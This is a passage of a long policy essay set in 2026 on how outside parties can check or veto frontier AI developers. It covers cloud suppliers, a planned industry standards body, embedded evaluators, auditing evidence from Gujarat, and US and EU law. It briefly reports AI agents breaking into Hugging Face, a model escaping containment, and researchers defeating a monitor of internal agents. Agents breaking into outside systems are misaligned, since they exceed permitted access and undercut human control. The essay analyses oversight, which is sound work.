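Nobody invoked the clause. OpenAI and Microsoft traded it away in stages for things they wanted more, such as a longer licence for Microsoft and more freedom for OpenAI to work with other cloud companies. Schelling's house buyer has the same problem if the third party to his bet agrees to cancel it. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the public's benefit, but the public was not a party to the contract and could not object.

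### Why a cloud supplier would seldom cut off a developer

Frontier developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A supplier can suspend a customer's accounts, deliver new chips late or decline to renew a contract. The supplier's power covers internal use as well as public releases, so it is broader than the Deployment Safety Board's was.

Standard cloud contracts let the supplier suspend a customer that breaks the law, threatens security or violates the supplier's rules on acceptable use. Suppliers sometimes act on these terms. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and a federal judge refused to order it to resume. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the Israeli military was using them for mass surveillance.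 Both suppliers faced public anger, and neither gave up much revenue by acting.

A supplier also usually knows too little to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous. It can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which is enough to spot a large training run. But it usually cannot inspect the customer's code and data, so it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons. Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that suppliers could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules on a government's behalf. A supplier would then not have to judge the danger itself.

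Anthropic's contracts show why a supplier is unlikely to make that decision alone. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of its draft prospectus, quoted by Mowshowitz, the company owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. It owes about $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

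Contracts like these make it more expensive for Anthropic to pause. If it stops a training run, it still has to pay for the chips, although it can use some of them to serve customers. Google and Amazon lose nothing at first if Anthropic pauses, but a supplier that cuts off the service itself probably cannot charge for it and may owe damages.

The suppliers also need Anthropic to grow. Payments of $450 billion over seven to ten years average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. That rate would cover the cloud bills but leave little for anything else. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it is in no immediate danger of missing a payment. But to pay in full for a decade, it will have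 to sell much more than it does now or keep raising money.

Google and Amazon also own large stakes in Anthropic. These stakes carry almost no votes but would probably lose value if the company slowed down. Google owns 13.4 percent, so a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost it $6.7 billion for every $1 trillion that Anthropic is worth.

Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might benefit from a delay. But a supplier that cut off a rival in the name of safety would risk an antitrust suit and alarm its other cloud customers. The cutoff might not stop Anthropic either, because Google and Amazon each account for only about a quarter of the $450 billion and Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere. That move would take time because the two companies' own chips need different software.

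### A standards body run by competitors

Unlike partners and suppliers, competitors have a motive to oppose a developer's release. OpenAI loses customers when Anthropic releases a better model, so it would benefit from seeing that model held back, whether or not the model was safe. Rivals who want to check one another therefore need a standard that none of them can interpret in its own favor.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei called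 for a slower pace in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then planned to proceed without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December, SAFA still appeared to be only a plan.

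The fullest description is in a Chinese summary of that reporting by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would do four things:

- support outside testing of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what the companies' existing voluntary pledges require in practice
- accredit independent auditors

The third task, interpreting pledges, could do a lot of good. In 2023, for example, a body with that job could have settled how OpenAI should calculate the fifth of its compute it had promised to superalignment.

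The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing, but some planners doubt it has the resources to keep up. They did not expect the standards to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though any company whose models became capable enough might be covered later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

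The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and, according to 李, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. Both know the subject extremely well, but if the same few experts advise the standards body, the government and the developers' own overseers, all three could fail to catch a mistake those experts share.

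SAFA would have far less power than FINRA, the body it is modeled on. An AI developer that left SAFA, or never joined, could carry on as before. By contrast, US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing so. FINRA can also fine its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

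Customers or insurers could give SAFA's judgements some weight by insisting on its approval. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires outside auditors, and SAFA could decide who qualifies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

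Membership might also expose a developer to legal action under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Baker Botts reports that the agency is already investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that advertised its compliance with SAFA's standards and secretly ignored them would be easier to pursue than one that broke a vague promise to be careful.

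### What competition law would allow

The complaint that joint safety rules amount to a cartel has already reached the courts. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, not just evidence that competitors behaved alike. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in social media posts, but it is not obvious that those endorsements amount to an agreement.

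Setting safety standards together is normally lawful. A 2004 statute limits the damages that standards organisations face if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests and let people appeal, which could be difficult for a body that three developers run. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. A SAFA standard that excluded open models without a good safety reason could lead to a similar case.

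SAFA would launch without government oversight, so copying FINRA would not give it the legal protection that comes with such oversight. Government supervision would be the strongest argument for letting SAFA punish anyone. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections with two outside brokers and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court found the exchange liable under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. Later decisions protected conduct that the SEC did supervise.

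An exemption from Congress would solve this problem for the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and suggest ways to structure safety talks until the federal government acts. For now, SAFA could publish tests, collect incident reports and accredit auditors at fairly low legal risk. An order forbidding a member to release a model would carry much more legal risk, and a developer that disliked the order could leave SAFA.

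## What outside evaluators can see and what they can stop

An inspection right only partly divides control. It gives an outsider information that the developer might prefer to keep private, but the developer still makes every decision.

Publishing that information restrains a developer only if it makes the expected loss from breaking a promise large enough. In the earlier example, a developer would lose 10 by holding back a dangerous model and only 4 by breaking its word. Suppose the developer would lose another 12 if the breach were publicly proven. If an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of noticing the breach and a 50 percent chance of getting usable evidence past the company's redactions, the expected extra loss is 4.8. The total is 8.8, which is still less than 10, so the developer releases the model. If the chance of getting the evidence out rises to 80 percent, the total is about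 11.7, and the developer would lose less by holding the model back.

Somebody who reads the report has to impose that extra loss. Customers can buy from a rival, employees can resign or refuse to work on a release, investors can sell their shares, and a regulator can investigate or sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had helped investigate the break-in, but Hugging Face had already disclosed it, so the state might have sued without any evaluator's help.

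Publication is least effective when the harm happens before the report comes out. A report cannot recover stolen weights, and customers cannot boycott a model that the developer uses only internally.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV, which carried Reuters' report, adds that the six could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

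METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is offering other evaluators less:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
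| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

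Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because the agency that employs a bank examiner can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR can only write about one.

The two sides had argued about publication beforehand. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR set out its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

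METR had worked under more restrictive terms until then. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. METR's largest study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also began before the new arrangement.

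| METR's work on Anthropic | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Review and edit it | METR approved the final version |
| Review of a chapter on misalignment, 20 October | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes to wording |
| Study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Redact anything not already public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
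| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Redact narrowly defined categories | No report on METR's public list by 23 November |

The embedded team's terms are clearly better on paper, but nobody outside has seen how Anthropic applies them to an embarrassing finding.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

The November study shows how much more an evaluator can learn from inside a company. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about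 12 times as productive, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

The estimate relied partly on three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

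But readers couldn't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's study harder to verify. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

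This argument is serious because some evidence about dangerous research could also help people carry it out. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would want to keep the same facts from its competitors even if they posed no danger. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, so they may have to leave out a larger share of what they learn.

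In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on a verdict without the evidence behind it. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. The November study gave readers METR's conclusions but too little of the evidence to judge which kind it was.

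METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy seemed to have been crossed already. In a May review, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its claim that risk from automated research was very low.

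Anthropic did not have to act on any of these findings. It decides whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, so the training delay that Amodei announced later in November was not a response to METR's publication. METR's researchers may have influenced the decision to delay privately while working inside the company.

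METR's study appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but investors had little reason to punish the company for the findings. The faster progress that alarms people worried about losing control of AI is attractive to investors who want to own part of a fast-growing company.

### OpenAI's more limited version

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

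| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
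| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it said its staff would see raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), many records of past training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can publish both the request and the answer.

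Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of NPR's report, adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR used interviews and informal Slack polls for its November study.

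Apollo's team also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can disclose that the company refused to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the deal.

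OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap if the aim is to make pledges credible. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious limit, because METR could not have published its main finding about Anthropic under the same rule.

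OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has an advantage over publication alone because it gives an evaluator's findings to people who can halt a release. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has that power, and can take concerns directly to the committee's members. A developer that cannot safely publish its evidence could still let a body like this one read all of it. However, outsiders may never learn what the committee did with the findings.

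Even narrow access is useful when a developer wants to find its own mistakes. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI had good reason to fix even without the threat of embarrassment. Evaluators have a much harder job if the company is hiding something.

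### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and a second researcher, Mikita Balesni, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

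Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a confidential document may both break a company rule and help the investigation. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, and whether anyone had authorised it, to judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

Balesni later said that in the week he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised the auditors the same access as employees. After the November announcement, Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

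Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI employee who notices a problem now has to wonder whether she could lose her job for telling an assessor. A rule letting any employee speak privately to an assessor, without asking a manager first, would make that much less likely. METR asked for private interviews in its October conditions, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo provides a list of approved contacts instead.

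### Who selects and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's choice is slightly limited because its trust must approve the reviewers of its risk reports. OpenAI can also approve or reject the individual Transluce employees who work in its offices, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Developers pay some outside evaluators but not others. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic pays for that work directly. Anthropic has said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

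A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without paying it, because the evaluator needs access to do its work. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an agreement between METR and Anthropic, announced in September, that lasted only eight weeks. An evaluator that hopes for a renewal has a reason to avoid offending the developer, which can simply let the agreement end.

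Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests independence, but an assessor that a developer wants to buy may also hope for a better offer.

METR has faced the most pointed criticism. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued that part of its funding comes from the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bass said the money reaches METR through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, which owns Anthropic shares, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that works with the foundation. Protos, which reported the claims without verifying them, cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8 percent of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring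 him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said none of the shares had gone to his organisation.

Coefficient Giving and METR also have personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was a trustee of Anthropic's trust when METR became independent in 2023.

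METR says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Developers do give it free use of their models for testing. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill.

These ties are a conflict of interest, because a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares could lose far more from a damaging report than METR's whole budget. But Protos mentions no case in which a donor changed a finding, and METR has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR's staff, its donors and Anthropic's founders also come from the same small community, so they may overlook the same things. Using evaluators with different backgrounds and funders would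 help more than finding one organisation with no ties.

Even an independent evaluator may lack the time and staff to be thorough. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves acknowledged these problems.

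### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Few studies have measured how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The best known comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor.

From 2009 to 2011, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random instead of letting the factories choose them. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year,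 auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Factories then reduced their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

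The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors slant their reports to please the companies that hire them, and that better incentives can largely stop this.

The Gujarat example applies to AI developers only with some care. METR doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs their consent, and a central pool of money would not change that. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because few organisations can do the work. Repeating a sample of their tests would be easier, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control, whereas engineers in Gujarat could measure soot against a legal limit.

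The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because Gujarat's regulator could penalise polluters and close the worst ones. If an evaluator reports honestly on an AI model but nobody has the power to act on the report, the developer may carry on as before.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of oversight that it asks developers of frontier models to set up:

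1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that break into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
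4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's design resembles the way large banks organise risk management. Managers can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them, so the accord sensibly sends her findings to directors who are supposed to be independent of those managers. But the directors are still part of the company, and the accord gives the auditor no power to stop a release.

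It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company breaks no law by hiring a lenient auditor or ignoring a strict one, although it might by lying to the public about it.

The accord could even weaken a stronger promise, Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that its announcement did not mention that pledge. The accord asks only for an independent assessment of the company's controls, and a short, limited pilot may satisfy that requirement. The signatories did accept that lawmakers might eventually make these measures legal requirements, and California has already begun to set up a framework for independent verifiers.

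## Governments as holders of a veto

A developer can let its agreement with an evaluator lapse or ignore the White House accord, but it cannot dismiss a government. People who think only law can bind developers base much of their argument on this difference. But AI laws give governments quite different powers. Some let a state punish a developer for ignoring its own published policy, others require outside audits, and a few let officials take a model off the market.

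### Enforcing the policies that developers write

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets a court enforce a developer's safety policy. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

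Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Much of the evidence would come from the developer, which must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The developer must also send the office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Anthropic took in an average of $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of that size would not deter it from a valuable release. Losing the case in public might hurt more. But a developer can legally avoid the case by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore make it more credible that a developer will follow its current policy, but not that the policy will stay the same. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped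 its promise to pause, as it did in February.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that developers could not have rewritten themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban.

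Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. An audit can reveal breaches that an attorney general relying on a company's own reports might never hear about, but requiring one doesn't give the auditor a veto.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

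The European Union has gone further than the three states. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can check a developer's claims about a model for itself. Its AI Office can demand documents, test the model, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to help. A panel of scientists can also alert the office to a danger. A developer that refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 would be about $1.05 billion. The company could challenge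 the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act also lets the Commission turn a pledge into a legal duty. Before it orders any measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to take particular steps against a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. The developer then loses the power to amend its own promise, a power it keeps under California's law.

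These powers apply to models on the European market, so they offer little protection against a model that an American company uses only to build its successor. A developer could also respond to a strict order by leaving Europe. Few would do so lightly, because the market is valuable, but a developer that expected its next model to transform its business might accept the loss for a while.

### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

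The United States has no law like the EU's, but its government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model a few days earlier as the public version of its more restricted Mythos 5.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

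The US government was worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way to do so. The partner's discovery therefore helped to restrain the developer, but only because the government acted on it.

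Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without any trick. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

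The suspension lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department let some American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither Anthropic nor the government explained what had changed technically.

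This was a real veto, and it took effect within hours on a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also influenced a competitor, since OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But it probably did little to make safety pledges more credible. Outsiders didn't know what standard Fable 5 had failed, so they couldn't predict which model the government would stop next. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Commerce said it was concerned about safeguards, but the order was in a private letter, so outsiders couldn't check whether the court dispute had played a part.

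### American proposals for a blocking power

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The main bill that would create such a process is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. They took it from a larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

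The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California. The very largest would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing would give the government some control over audit quality, though developers would still choose among the licensed auditors.

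The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order could generally last up to 90 days and the Secretary could renew it. The attorney general could ask a federal court in Washington to enforce either kind.

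Breaking an emergency order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 5 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a rich developer might pay it for a while. But anyone who willfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which gives executives a personal reason to comply even if their company can afford the fines.

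Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, would give the final say to a judge. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. The court could also halt internal use of the model. Cimino argued that the power to stop a model is large enough to need protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever uses that power.

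Mowshowitz quotes a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin says the draft sets an "enormously high bar" for the government. Mowshowitz himself objected to the order of events. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be the evaluator, whom the company would have picked. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

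The disagreement about timing matters because there are risks both in waiting for a judge and in acting without one. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each day of doing irreversible harm. If a judge takes two weeks to decide, there is about a 13 percent chance that the harm happens first. But an official who can act alone may suspend a safe model by mistake or out of spite, and the developer then loses two weeks of sales before a judge can lift the suspension. The best arrangement is probably an immediate order that soon expires unless a court confirms it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders do expire, but only after 45 days, which is two and a half times as long as the Fable 5 suspension lasted.

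Mowshowitz also complained that the draft kept California's high thresholds for catastrophic harm, which he gives as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents caused neither when they broke into Hugging Face. Cimino answered that the draft separately requires a developer to report any model that escapes containment and gets into outside systems. Such a report would alert the government to the break-in, but it wouldn't show that the break-in alone was enough for a court to block the model.

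| Power | Who decides | What they must find | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Sale or supply in the EU |
| US export controls, used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern, which it did not detail in its letter | Access by foreign nationals |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use |
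| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards | Release and internal use |

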